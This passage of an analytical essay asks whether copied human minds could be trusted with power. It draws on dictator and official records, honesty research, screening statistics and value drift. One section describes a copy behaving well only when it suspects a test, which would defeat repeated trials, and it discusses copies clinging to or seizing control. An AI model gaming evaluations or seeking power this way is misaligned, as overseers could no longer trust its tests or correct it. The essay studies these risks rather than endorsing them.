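In *The Dictator Effect* (2015), the economic historians Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden reported that economies tend to do worse the longer a dictator has been in power, especially in young states. This fits the idea that power gradually corrupts, but other explanations fit too. A dictator may run out of good ideas, or circumstances may change while the dictator's methods don't. Or the dictators who last longest may be those who were always willing to harm the economy to keep their supporters loyal.

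Repression is even harder to interpret. A ruler who crushes all opposition will probably last longer, so long reigns and repression would go together even if no ruler's character ever changed. To test whether holding power makes rulers more repressive, researchers would have to follow the same rulers over time and compare them with similar people who had left office, but very few people are similar enough to a dictator for that comparison.

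The evidence on constraints is stronger. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office of illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. Economic growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain, and the effect was strongest in autocracies. So who the ruler is matters more when nobody can stop them. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *How Dictatorships Work* that dictatorships rule about 40% of countries but have carried out nearly 85% of mass killings by governments since the fall of the Berlin Wall. That is roughly eight times as many per country as in democracies. A lack of constraints can't explain the whole difference, because countries on the edge of civil war are also more likely to end up with dictators.

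### Ordinary officials who could get away with it

Mayors' behavior is probably better evidence than Stalin's of how the hotelier would behave, and some mayors have been part of something close to an experiment. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Mayors could serve only two terms in a row, so some of the audited mayors could run for re-election and others couldn't. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), found that those who could run misappropriated 27% less than those who couldn't.

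The lottery randomized which towns were audited, but not which mayors were in their second term. Because second-term mayors had more experience, and perhaps more skill at stealing, Ferraz and Finan also compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win a second term. They still found a difference. This is abuse of office, which is far less serious than a takeover. The effect was also moderate. Most of the theft went on even when mayors faced reelection, and most of whatever kept them honest remained when they could not run again.

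In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that an audit reduced a town's later corruption by about 8%. Mayors in audited towns seemed more worried about legal trouble.

For years, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines because they had immunity. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from the most corrupt countries ran up far more unpaid tickets, while those from countries such as Norway and Sweden had almost none. In 2002 the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic plates, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%.

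Enforcement solved nearly the whole problem, but some diplomats didn't need it. They parked legally for years when only habit or conscience made them do so. We could reasonably expect the same of their copies, at least for parking. But parking by a fire hydrant gains a diplomat only a few minutes, and we can't assume that a habit strong enough to resist that temptation would also be strong enough to resist the chance to control a country.

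### Three who left and two who stayed

George Washington gave up power twice. In 1783, after leading the American army to victory over Britain, he resigned his command and went home. In 1797 he left the presidency after two terms, although no law prevented a third. The first resignation is more impressive. Earlier in 1783, some of his unpaid officers had been considering defying a weak Congress, and Washington had talked them out of it. He might have failed if he had tried to rule, but he had a better chance than the early Roman dictators. Leaving was easier, though, because he had land and safety, had no children to put on a throne, and gained in reputation when he left.

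The emperor Diocletian took power in Rome in 284 and retired in 305 after a serious illness. He made his co-emperor Maximian abdicate on the same day. Maximian returned to politics within two years and died in 310 after a last failed attempt to regain power. Diocletian refused an invitation to return, supposedly because he was so happy growing cabbages. The two men had held nearly the same position and left it at the same time, so they presumably acted differently afterward because their characters differed.

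Two years before he retired, though, Diocletian began the worst persecution of Christians in Roman history. Sulla also gave up power, but only after a massacre. Willingness to leave office is a separate trait from decency in it, so an owner who wants both will have to look for both. Retirement also didn't protect Diocletian's family. A later emperor, Licinius, had Diocletian's wife and daughter killed, which may have discouraged other emperors from retiring.

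Rawlings, the Ghanaian president who wanted to stay in office, is the modern case. He took power in a coup in 1979, handed it to an elected government within months, and took it back at the end of 1981. He later won two elections and left in January 2001, when the constitution required it. By his own account, he left because staying wouldn't have worked. Ghana's 1992 constitution probably also helped by protecting members of his military government from prosecution. Ghana got a peaceful transfer of power without having to change the character of a man who had twice overthrown a government.

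Porfirio Díaz of Mexico started with better principles. In 1876 he led a rebellion, under the slogan of no re-election, against a president who wanted another term. He obeyed his own rule in 1880 by stepping down in favor of an ally, but he returned in 1884, had the constitution changed so that he could stay, and remained in office until a revolution drove him into exile in 1911. An observer in 1881 would have counted him among the rulers who gave up power. His career also shows a risk in Dixon and Landau's proposal, since a break from office did not stop him from returning when an ally held the presidency in between.

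Bashar al-Asad may be the closest modern example of an ordinary professional being handed a dictatorship. He was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother, whom their father had groomed to rule Syria, died in a car accident in 1994. Asad became president in 2000. In his first months he released political prisoners and tolerated open political discussion, but by the end of 2001 the police had arrested many of the participants. When protests broke out in 2011, he used force against the protesters. The war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people, and he fled to Russia in December 2024.

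We don't know whether Asad ever meant to reform the country. If he did, he had to do it through his father's officers and party officials, many of whom would have lost their positions and perhaps their lives. He was also a dictator's son, so he isn't representative of eye doctors. Still, nothing in his medical career would have warned anyone, and a copy of the young Asad would have seemed trustworthy.

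In these five careers, early conduct was a poor guide to who would give up power. Díaz stayed on after starting out with a principle, while Rawlings left despite having started with a coup. The three who left all had somewhere safe to go, or thought they did, and Rawlings also faced a rule that he couldn't change. Díaz could change the rules, and Asad inherited a regime whose members depended on his staying. Of the three who left, only Washington and Diocletian clearly could have stayed, so they are the best evidence in the group that some people can be trusted with that choice.

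### From rulers to an ordinary person's copy

The historical record of rulers makes abuse look more likely than it would be for a copy of an ordinary person, because people who want power are more likely to pursue it. In many countries, the ruthless are also more likely to get it.

The size of the correction depends on how much ambition helps people become president. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of presidents tried to evade their term limits. If someone willing to do this is five times as likely to become president as someone who isn't, then only one ordinary person in six would do it in the same position. If the willing are only twice as likely, the figure is one in three.

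Politics also filters out some dangerous people. A president has usually been watched for decades by voters, colleagues and journalists, and Roman consuls mostly chose former consuls as dictators. When one angry consul instead named a former slave of his family, the Romans made the appointee resign. Someone erratic or easily flattered might never get through such a process but could still be copied. In this respect, the record of rulers and officials understates the risk from ordinary people, particularly the risk of blunders and petty abuse.

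Lack of opportunity has the same effect and is probably more important. Suppose that a third of the presidents who didn't try were like Rawlings, and would have tried if their odds had been better. Two-thirds of presidents would then be willing. With the same fivefold advantage for ambition, the share of ordinary people who would be willing rises from one in six to about two in seven. That is within the range Barnett guessed for how many people would take $10 trillion without anyone's consent. This result is a guess because its inputs are, but only quite extreme assumptions would bring it down to zero, the rate among the early Roman dictators.

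The retirement problem can distort the estimate in either direction. Many rulers hold on to power because what they have already done makes it unsafe to leave. A copy on its first day has no victims and no rivals in prison, so if it can expect a decent existence after the job, the record of old dictators exaggerates the danger. But if the owner intends to delete the copy afterward, it has no safe way to leave even on its first day, and the record could understate the danger.

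## Choosing which person to copy

The record of rulers and officials suggested that at least one ordinary person in six, and perhaps two in seven, would cling to power if the odds were good. An owner who copied someone at random would run about that risk. But the owner needs only one suitable person and can take time to find them. Anna Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, counted this as an advantage of copying people. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so they could start choosing candidates before the technology exists.

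Psychologists usually check a selection test by giving it to a large group, waiting, and comparing people's scores with what they went on to do. A supermarket chain can check a test for theft this way because it employs thousands of cashiers, some of whom steal. Nobody can check whether a test predicts good conduct in someone running at a thousand times human speed, because nobody has been in that position. Heads of government come closest, but there are few of them, they rarely fill in questionnaires, and most of them strongly wanted the job. Researchers have therefore checked the available tests against minor misconduct, such as lying for €5 or skipping work.

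A test can predict these smaller things well and still miss how a person would act when much more is at stake. A cashier who refuses on principle to steal and one who is waiting for a larger sum should both pass a good theft test. The difference between them may not show until a copy of one of them runs a central bank.

### Honesty when nobody can check

The most useful trait to measure is probably Honesty-Humility, one of six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* describes it as a person's willingness not to exploit others even when doing so would benefit them and carry little risk of punishment, which is close to what an owner wants to know.

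*Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) combined 16 studies, with 5,002 responses, to see whether the trait predicts real cheating. In a typical study, people rolled a die or tossed a coin in private and won about €5 if they reported a specified result. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but they could estimate how many were willing to. If a result comes up 25% of the time by chance and 45% of people report it, about 27% must be willing to lie. Across all the studies, the estimate was 26%.

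The odds of lying roughly halved with each standard deviation increase in Honesty-Humility. People one standard deviation below average had a 38.1% chance of lying, compared with 14.8% for people one standard deviation above. At two standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in forty reaches, the chance was 8.5%. If the pattern continues, the highest scorer in a random group of 1,000 would still have about a 4% chance of lying for €5.

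People described their own honesty on the questionnaire, including whether they would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught. They might have behaved honestly in the game only to match their earlier answers, but the link between answers and behavior was no weaker when the two were at least two weeks apart. The participants also had little to gain from flattering answers, whereas someone who hopes to be the original for a powerful copy has a great deal to gain.

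Heck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the share of people who lied stayed about the same when the stakes rose substantially. That is encouraging, but the stakes were limited to sums a researcher could afford to pay.

Honesty also seems to last. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, tested 1,916 people three times over up to three years, using different games and rewarding them with either money or escape from tedious work. In most cases, people who were dishonest once tended to be dishonest again. But every game rewarded a lie that nobody could prove, and earlier researchers who compared very different situations had found much less consistency. Thielmann warns in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* that we always have to be careful about generalizing from one situation to another. Ruling people is very different from reporting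 a die roll, so these results support a stable trait but don't show that it extends to how people use power.

Guilt-proneness, or how readily someone expects to feel guilty about doing wrong, may predict even better whether people repay trust. In *Who Is Trustworthy?*, Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) found across six studies that it predicted this better than a variety of other personality traits. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, the most guilt-prone people in one game were 1.6 times as likely to return half the money as people in the middle of the scale. Guilt can restrain people without outside enforcement, but only if they think they are doing wrong, and a copy might persuade itself that taking control was its duty.

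The assessment should also measure moral identity, because in DeCelles's studies people who scored high on it became less selfish when they felt powerful. Few other predictors have evidence of this kind.

An owner will also want to exclude people with narcissistic or psychopathic traits. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2024) found that these traits, along with Machiavellianism and sadism, were all linked to dishonesty. Nearly all of the link came from what the four traits share, roughly a readiness to gain at other people's expense. Self-control had no relation to dishonesty, so a candidate's discipline is not evidence of honesty.

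Unselfishness also matters, but it may not be enough. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* discusses the extreme altruist, whose values hardly refer to themselves and whose copy might serve other altruists about as well as their own copies would. Such a person wouldn't fight their copy over property. But someone who cares intensely about how the whole world turns out has more reason to seize control of it than someone who wants a quiet life, so it also matters that the person's ambitions are modest.

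### What integrity tests predict

Many employers screen applicants with integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and attitudes to rule-breaking. Researchers judge these tests by their validity, the correlation between people's scores and their behavior. A validity of 0 means the test is useless, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 results and estimated that integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance with a validity of 0.41. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) included only the 104 studies that met professional standards and estimated a validity of 0.15 for job performance. Its estimate for counterproductive behavior, which includes theft and absenteeism, was 0.32.

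The 0.32 depends heavily on how the misconduct was measured. The validity was 0.42 when people reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when the data came from employee records and 0.11 when other people reported it. Someone who admits to bad attitudes on a test will probably also admit to bad behavior on a survey, which inflates the 0.42. Employee records understate the validity because they contain only the misconduct that somebody noticed.

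Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that the lower estimates came from only part of the available data. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their inclusion criteria. They had also found that studies by the tests' publishers reported a validity of 0.27 for predicting job performance, compared with 0.12 in other studies. An owner with a lot at stake should probably plan on the lower figures.

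*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* reports that integrity tests predict disruptive behavior in general better than they predict theft alone. Seizing power is much rarer and more specific than theft, so the tests presumably predict it even less well.

Personality questionnaires appear to predict misconduct at work better. Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues found in *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (2019) that the six HEXACO traits explained 32% of the variation in misconduct, compared with 19% for the older Big Five model. Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues found in *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* (2020) that the fairness part of Honesty-Humility, which reflects how far someone avoids fraud, explained almost as much as all six traits together. Most of the data in that comparison came from questionnaires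 about misconduct, so the figures may be too high for the same reason as the 0.42.

### Who reaches the top

Owners may prefer to copy someone who already runs a large organization. In 2010 Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 managers and executives whose companies had picked them for development programs. Eight of them, about 4%, reached the usual clinical cutoff for psychopathy, a far higher share than in the general population. But eight is a small number, and a 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay and colleagues found only a weak link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Emily Grijalva and colleagues reported in 2015 that narcissistic people are more likely to emerge as leaders but aren't better at leading overall.

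Most executives are not psychopaths, but the ways organizations choose leaders seem to slightly favor some of the wrong people. Interviews are probably part of the reason. Babiak's high scorers impressed colleagues as communicators but got poor marks for teamwork and performance. An owner who relied on a few long conversations with each candidate to choose whom to copy would give the charming ones the same advantage.

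In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda classifies leaders by how they rose, which offers another way to assess a candidate's career. "Filtered" leaders spent years in posts where colleagues could watch them and block their promotion. "Unfiltered" leaders reached the top quickly, by luck, inheritance or crisis. Filtering removes unusual people, so a filtered leader tends to do roughly what the other finalists would have done. Unfiltered leaders vary much more, and Mukunda finds them among both the best and the worst American presidents. Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress, is his leading example of an unfiltered success.

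Anyone choosing a person to copy should probably prefer a filtered one, meaning someone whose long career has let others judge them. An owner who copies a gifted stranger after some interviews and a brain scan is choosing an unfiltered leader. The copy might be brilliant and worth much more than a competent one, but it might also be disastrous and impossible to remove.

However, filtering removes only faults that colleagues can see and dislike, and a ruthless organization may promote people for being ruthless. Stalin worked for years alongside the other leading Bolsheviks, and many of them underestimated him until it was too late to stop him.

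### Who volunteers

The kind of person who applies for a powerful job depends on what the job offers. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) found that students in India who cheated in a simple game were more likely to want government jobs. Each of 669 students rolled a die 42 times in private and earned more for higher totals. About 34% reported totals so high that an honest player would reach them only 1% of the time. Students whose reported totals were above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want to work for the government.

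Hanna and Wang also gave the game to 165 government nurses, whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had checked at random over two years for an earlier experiment. Although the nurses played only for candy, those with above-median dice totals were about seven percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent. Answers to direct questions about bribery and promotion predicted neither absence nor dice totals, possibly because people who cheat also know which answers sound good. This is some of the best evidence that people's responses to a small hidden temptation reveal how they behave in a real job.

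Denmark shows the opposite pattern. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) ran a similar game with students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the rest. Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) likewise found that applicants to the German police were more trustworthy than non-applicants.

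An obvious explanation is that an Indian official has more chances to take bribes than a Danish one. In Denmark, dishonest students cared more about money and preferred the private sector, where salaries were higher. When Barfort and colleagues had students choose between hypothetical jobs at different salaries, higher public-sector pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. The study measured preferences rather than actual careers, but the results suggest that an owner could attract more dishonest candidates by offering too much pay.

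An open call for people to copy would offer great influence and perhaps a kind of immortality. The two in five people who would pay to control a stranger's money might be especially keen to reply. Asking volunteers for a sacrifice to deter such people can backfire. In *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, Houdek, Bahník and colleagues (2021) let people choose between a game in which they could cheat and one in which they couldn't. People who chose the first game cheated more than people the researchers assigned to it at random. When the first game had an entry fee, fewer people chose it, but those who did cheated even more, presumably because only people who planned to cheat a lot found the fee worth paying.

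It might be better to approach people who haven't applied, though some of the best candidates would probably refuse. Refusal wouldn't prove that a person is virtuous, since they may just dislike the idea of living in a data center.

### Screening a thousand candidates

Suppose an owner has 1,000 candidates, of whom 300 would abuse great power. A test catches 80% of the 300 and wrongly rejects 20% of the other 700. It passes 60 abusers and 560 others, so 9.7% of the 620 people who pass would abuse power. If the owner then gives those 620 a second test that is equally good and whose errors are unrelated to the first test's, 12 abusers and 448 others will pass, and the share falls to 2.6%.

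This example assumes quite a good test, whose correlation with abuse is about 0.57. That is roughly the combined correlation of the six HEXACO traits with misconduct at work. The table shows how a single test would perform if it also passed 620 people but was less accurate.

| Correlation with abuse of power | Abusers among the 620 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless test) | 186 | 30% |
| 0.15 (integrity tests, employee records) | 153 | 25% |
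| 0.32 (integrity tests, all measures) | 115 | 19% |
| 0.57 (the example) | 60 | 9.7% |

Integrity tests correlate so weakly with misconduct in employee records that screening people with them barely helps. These correlations are all for ordinary misconduct, so the tests probably predict abuse of great power even less well.

The owner has to find only one original, so they can set a stricter pass mark than an ordinary employer, who has to fill many posts and can't turn away too many good applicants. If the test in the example caught 95% of abusers but also rejected half of everyone else, 15 abusers and 350 others would pass, and abusers would make up 4.1% of those who passed after a single test.

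Adding tests helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the 60 abusers who passed the first test are good at giving the answers an examiner wants, and the next test is another questionnaire. All 60 pass again, while the test rejects a fifth of the 560 decent candidates. Abusers now make up 60 of the remaining 508 people, or 11.8%, up from 9.7% before the second test.

Real tests are likely to share mistakes in this way. *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* cites a study of students in which low Honesty-Humility was the most consistent predictor of putting on an act in interviews. So the people an owner most needs to catch are also the most likely to fake. Lie scales, which are meant to spot people who present themselves too favorably, don't solve the problem, because Hilbig and colleagues found they had no relation to actual dishonesty.

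Some candidates will pass every test without faking. A person may sincerely believe they would never abuse power, but change after a year of holding it, so their answers would be honest but wrong. Interviewing their friends won't help, since the friends have only seen them without power. It makes more sense to combine different kinds of evidence, such as the candidate's response to a temptation they don't know is a test, their record over a long career, and the opinions of people who have worked under them. Those opinions are especially valuable because former subordinates have seen how the candidate treats people who can't easily fight back.

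### Restarting the same mind

Once the copy exists, the owner can restore it from the same file before every test. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon proposed combining such repeated tests with carefully designed roles. This might make the copy's behavior far more predictable than any ordinary employee's.

In principle, repeated testing could show that a copy rarely gives in to temptation. If a copy gave in to 1% of temptations, its chance of resisting 300 independent ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A copy running 1,000 times as fast as a human could complete 300 trials of one subjective day each in just over seven hours.

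A 1% failure rate is still far too high for a copy that will face many temptations. After 100 of them, it would have a 63% chance of having given in at least once. A copy running at about a thousand times human speed, and facing one serious temptation per year of its own experience, would face 100 in about five weeks of calendar time. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, which a thousand machines could finish in three days.

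The main obstacle is therefore getting independent trials, not computing time. The calculation requires them, and trials of one mind usually aren't independent. A copy that refuses a bribe from a construction company will probably refuse the same bribe from a shipping company, for the same reason. If the 300 trials are really ten temptations with thirty variations each, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The testers would need temptations as varied as those the copy will meet in office, including ones that nobody has thought of.

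The copy may also suspect that it is being tested. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that an emulation in a secure laboratory could behave well in order to get out, much as a prisoner can obey the rules without sharing the prison's aims. If three of the 12 abusers left after two rounds of screening can recognize a test, repeated trials might expose only the other nine. That would leave three abusers among 451 people, or 0.7%, and further trials would never remove them. Ranking the candidates by their results might even favor these three, because a candidate who recognizes a test can behave perfectly during it.

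Doubt can also help the owner. Bradley and Saad note that the makers of an emulation could leave it unsure, even in real use, whether it was still in training. A copy that can never rule out a test has a reason to keep behaving well. This should work best on a copy with a narrow job and few sources of information. A copy that governs a country can send people to investigate, compare their reports and become fairly sure that it is not in a test.

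For the same reason, it would be hard to give a copy a convincing experience of power in a trial. The copy would have no real power, since the testers could always switch it off. It might behave as it would in office if it fully believed the illusion, but the illusion would need ministers, rivals and crowds who reacted as people do. If simple programs played those parts, the copy might realise it was in a trial. If the testers used other copies of people, they would be putting those people through the experiment too.

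### Whether such testing is acceptable

Salamon conceded that moral objections might prevent this kind of testing. Bradley and Saad explain why, using the example of an imaginary emulation called Emma, built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company that makes her tricks her into thinking she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and alters her mind when it dislikes the result. It also deletes many versions of her. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this may wrong her, including deception, confinement, suffering and destruction. They argue that if she has a mind like ours, doing this to her is about as bad as doing it to a human.

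The company might plead self-defense, since an untested Emma could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that the company chose to create the danger. The company might also make up for the harm by giving Emma a pleasant life afterwards, but that does nothing for the versions it deleted. The objection is weaker when a trial offers the copy a bribe and then ends painlessly than when it simulates a bereavement. But even the milder trial may end a person's existence if each restarted copy is a separate person.

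It would help if the person consented to testing before the scan. A faithful copy would remember agreeing, although it might change its mind once it was the one in the laboratory. It would also know to expect tests. The owner could ask the person to agree to unspecified tests at unspecified times, as bank employees accept surprise audits, but the tests would then show only how the copy behaves when it knows that someone may be watching.

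## Deciding how long a copy may run before its values change

Tests and references describe a copy as it is on its first day. A copy that runs 1,000 times faster than a human will be fifty years older in eighteen days and a thousand years older in a year. By then it may have little in common with the person the owner chose.

### What lasts over a lifetime

Psychologists measure how stable personality is by testing the same people twice and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

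Over the longest span anyone has studied, the correlation between earlier and later personality ratings was close to zero. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, followed Scots whose teachers had rated them at about 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. Of these, 174 rated themselves at 77, and most also got a rating from someone who knew them well. None of the six characteristics showed significant stability in the simple correlations, but evenness of mood showed modest stability in a more complicated model that allowed for differences between kinds of rater.

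Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, suspected that the earlier result was partly due to the method, because a teacher and a pensioner may mean different things by "conscientious". They instead compared 1,795 Americans' own answers from two tests fifty years apart. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between the two tests was 0.31, ranging from 0.13 for impulsiveness to 0.43 for a "mature personality" scale. Nearly everyone (98%) had clearly changed on at least one of ten traits. Most of the change was for the better, since people became calmer, tidier and more considerate.

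Both studies began with teenagers, but an owner would presumably copy an adult. In *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues combined results from 178,503 people and found that personality becomes more stable until young adulthood, with little further increase after 25. Narrow traits and harmful ones, which include the few an owner cares about most, were less stable than broad, healthy ones. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (2022), Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues found that stability falls again after about 50. They linked this decline to changes in health, so a copy without an ageing body might avoid it.

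*Personality over time* (2021), an article on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, estimates that adults' personality traits correlate at 0.98 with the same traits one year later, 0.82 after ten years and 0.45 after forty, after correction for measurement error. So the results of a good personality test should still be informative after a copy has lived ten years, which takes less than four days at 1,000 times human speed.

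Values matter more than personality here, and researchers know less about them. Replication Index also reworks a study by E. Lowell Kelly, who tested engaged couples in the 1930s and again about twenty years later. The implied ten-year correlation was 0.89 for religious values, 0.80 for political values (roughly, interest in power) and 0.67 for social values (roughly, concern for other people). If those rates continued for a century, the correlation with the starting values would be 0.11 for interest in power and 0.02 for concern for others. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to keep a copy kind, because concern for others would be the less stable of the two. But this was one unusual group of couples who had lived through a world war, and the gap between the two values may not hold elsewhere.

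A more recent paper, *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, reports that the values a person considers most important are much more stable than the ones they consider less important, and that personality traits don't show this pattern. Someone who values honesty most is therefore a better choice to copy than someone who is honest but cares more about winning.

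Long studies of adults' values are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports only a handful of studies that followed the same people over time, most of them for three years or less. One of the longer studies, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used German data covering 18 years, a period that a fast copy would live through in under a week.

We can't rely on the original to predict how they will change. In studies of more than 19,000 people, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) found that people of every age said they had changed a good deal in the past decade but expected to change much less in the next. The mistake seems to be general. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much personality and other characteristics change between the ages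 of 15 and 90. They expected personality to change less than almost all the others, including self-esteem and life satisfaction, but data from nearly 167,000 people showed that it changes about as much.

### Two forecasts for a thousand years

Suppose a trait keeps a correlation of 0.6 over fifty years, which is higher than Damian and colleagues found. A thousand years is twenty such periods. If the correlation keeps falling at the same rate, it ends at 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004.

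The trait may instead have a permanent part, perhaps because of genes. If *p* is the permanent share and the rest is multiplied by *d* each year, where *d* is less than 1, the correlation after *t* years is *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*ᵗ, which levels off at *p*. The table compares steady fading with a trait whose permanent share is 0.5. Both have a correlation of 0.6 at fifty years.

| Subjective time | Calendar time at a speed factor of 1,000 | Steady fading | Half permanent |
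|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 18 days | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 years | 37 days | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 200 years | 73 days | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 years | 1 year | 0.00004 | 0.50 |

The best forecast of someone's later standing on a trait is their first score, measured from the average, multiplied by the correlation between the two. When the correlation is zero, the copy is expected to be only as honest as an average person, and the owner's careful choice of original no longer makes a difference. For an original two standard deviations above average in honesty, the forecast after a thousand years is one standard deviation above average if half the trait is permanent, and exactly average if it fades steadily. In the die-rolling games that Heck and colleagues analyzed, that would raise the chance of lying for a few euros from 8.5% to about 15% in the first case or 25% in the second. The 25% is the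 rate for an average person, whom the owner's screening was meant to exclude.

Existing data fit both forecasts. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, drew two curves through the same adult test results, one falling to zero and the other leveling off near 0.55. They favored a model with a permanent part, and predicted that correlations starting in adolescence would level off at about 0.20 before correction for error. Fourteen years later, Damian and colleagues found 0.23, close to that prediction. However, a trait with no permanent part that fades by 2.3% a year would also give their corrected figure of 0.31.

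A third test helps show whether a trait fades steadily. If it does, the correlation between the first and third tests should equal the product of the correlations over the two shorter periods. Replication Index applies this to a study that tested people at the start of college, at the end of college and at 40. The two shorter correlations were 0.68 and 0.62, so steady fading predicts 0.42 over the whole period. The actual figure was 0.55, so at least part of the trait lasted better than steady fading predicts.

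How much of a person's personality lasts is disputed. Anusic and Schimmack's *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (2016) attributed 83% of the reliable differences between people's personalities to stable influences. That is hard to reconcile with a fifty-year correlation of 0.31, even allowing for the upheavals of adolescence. Schimmack later pointed out a related difficulty in *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (Replication Index, 2019). If the unstable part of these differences fades quickly, correlations over ten and twenty years should be the same, but they aren't.

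Even a perfect three-test study couldn't show that any part of personality is permanent. A part that fades by 0.1% a year would still be 95% intact after fifty years, and no personality test is precise enough to distinguish that from 100%. After a thousand years, only 37% would be left. To distinguish between the two columns in the table, researchers would have to retest adults a century or more after the first test, but almost all of them would have died by then.

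An experiment could settle how long copies can run before their values change. A laboratory could run a few hundred copies for 200 subjective years, which would take ten weeks, and give them the same questionnaire at intervals. The copies would need to have no power over anything during that time. Two centuries of this would be a strange thing to ask of anyone, and the results would apply only to copies that lived in similar conditions.

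There is also good reason to distrust both columns. The average person in Damian's study changed by about 0.6 standard deviations in fifty years, mostly toward maturity. If that continued for a thousand years, the average copy would be more than twelve standard deviations more mature than its original, which is absurd. Whatever drives change in a human life presumably stops or gives way to something else. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three sources of change in adults' values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed: events such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and milestones such as marriage and retirement. A fast copy would experience few of these, so it might change more slowly than a person, or it might change for reasons that no person has lived long enough to encounter.

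### Isolation and tedium

One of those reasons is loneliness. A copy running 10,000 times faster than a human waits about a week, by its own clock, for a reply that takes a human colleague one minute. Wyeth thought a copy might go insane at this speed if everything around it ran at the ordinary rate.

Prisoners in solitary confinement are the closest comparison for a copy with no company at its own speed. In 2014 Fatos Kaba and colleagues reported that people punished with solitary confinement in New York City's jails were 6.9 times as likely to harm themselves as other inmates. Some may have harmed themselves to get out of their cells, and angry or unstable people may be more likely to be put in solitary. A one-year study of Colorado prisoners found that on average their mental health did not get worse in segregation, though critics doubted that the questionnaires had captured their condition.

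A few people withstand decades of solitary confinement. Albert Woodfox spent more than forty years in Louisiana prisons, nearly all of them in solitary, and after his release in 2016 he wrote a lucid memoir about the principles he had held on to. A copy with a speed factor of 1,000 would live through forty years in about two weeks. But Woodfox had friends on the same tier and a political cause, and we remember him because he was exceptional.

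Antarctic stations are a better comparison for a small group of copies that run at the same speed. The crews volunteer, pass a psychological screening and have useful work to do, but they still tend to sleep badly and become irritable and low by midwinter. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues found in 2004 that about 5% of some 300 people had a diagnosable psychiatric disorder after a winter there, although many others describe the experience as good for them. The effects may also be physical. In 2019 Alexander Stahn and colleagues scanned nine people before and after fourteen months at a German station and found that part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had shrunk by about 7%. A brain emulation accurate enough to form memories might also reproduce this shrinkage.

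An Antarctic winter lasts less than a year, and a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a year in under nine hours. People who winter there also know when the ship or plane will come. A copy on a long assignment might have no such date, and nobody knows whether the 5% figure would hold in a tenth or hundredth winter.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible with experience, much as large software systems become harder to change with age. He guesses that they would have to retire or end after a career of perhaps a century or two, because fresher minds would outcompete them. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a human would finish that career in five to ten weeks. Hanson's guess is about how long a copy stays useful, and a rigid mind may keep its values better than a flexible one. It would also keep its mistakes, which matters if the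 copy holds an office that younger minds can't take away from it.

### Characters that drift within a conversation
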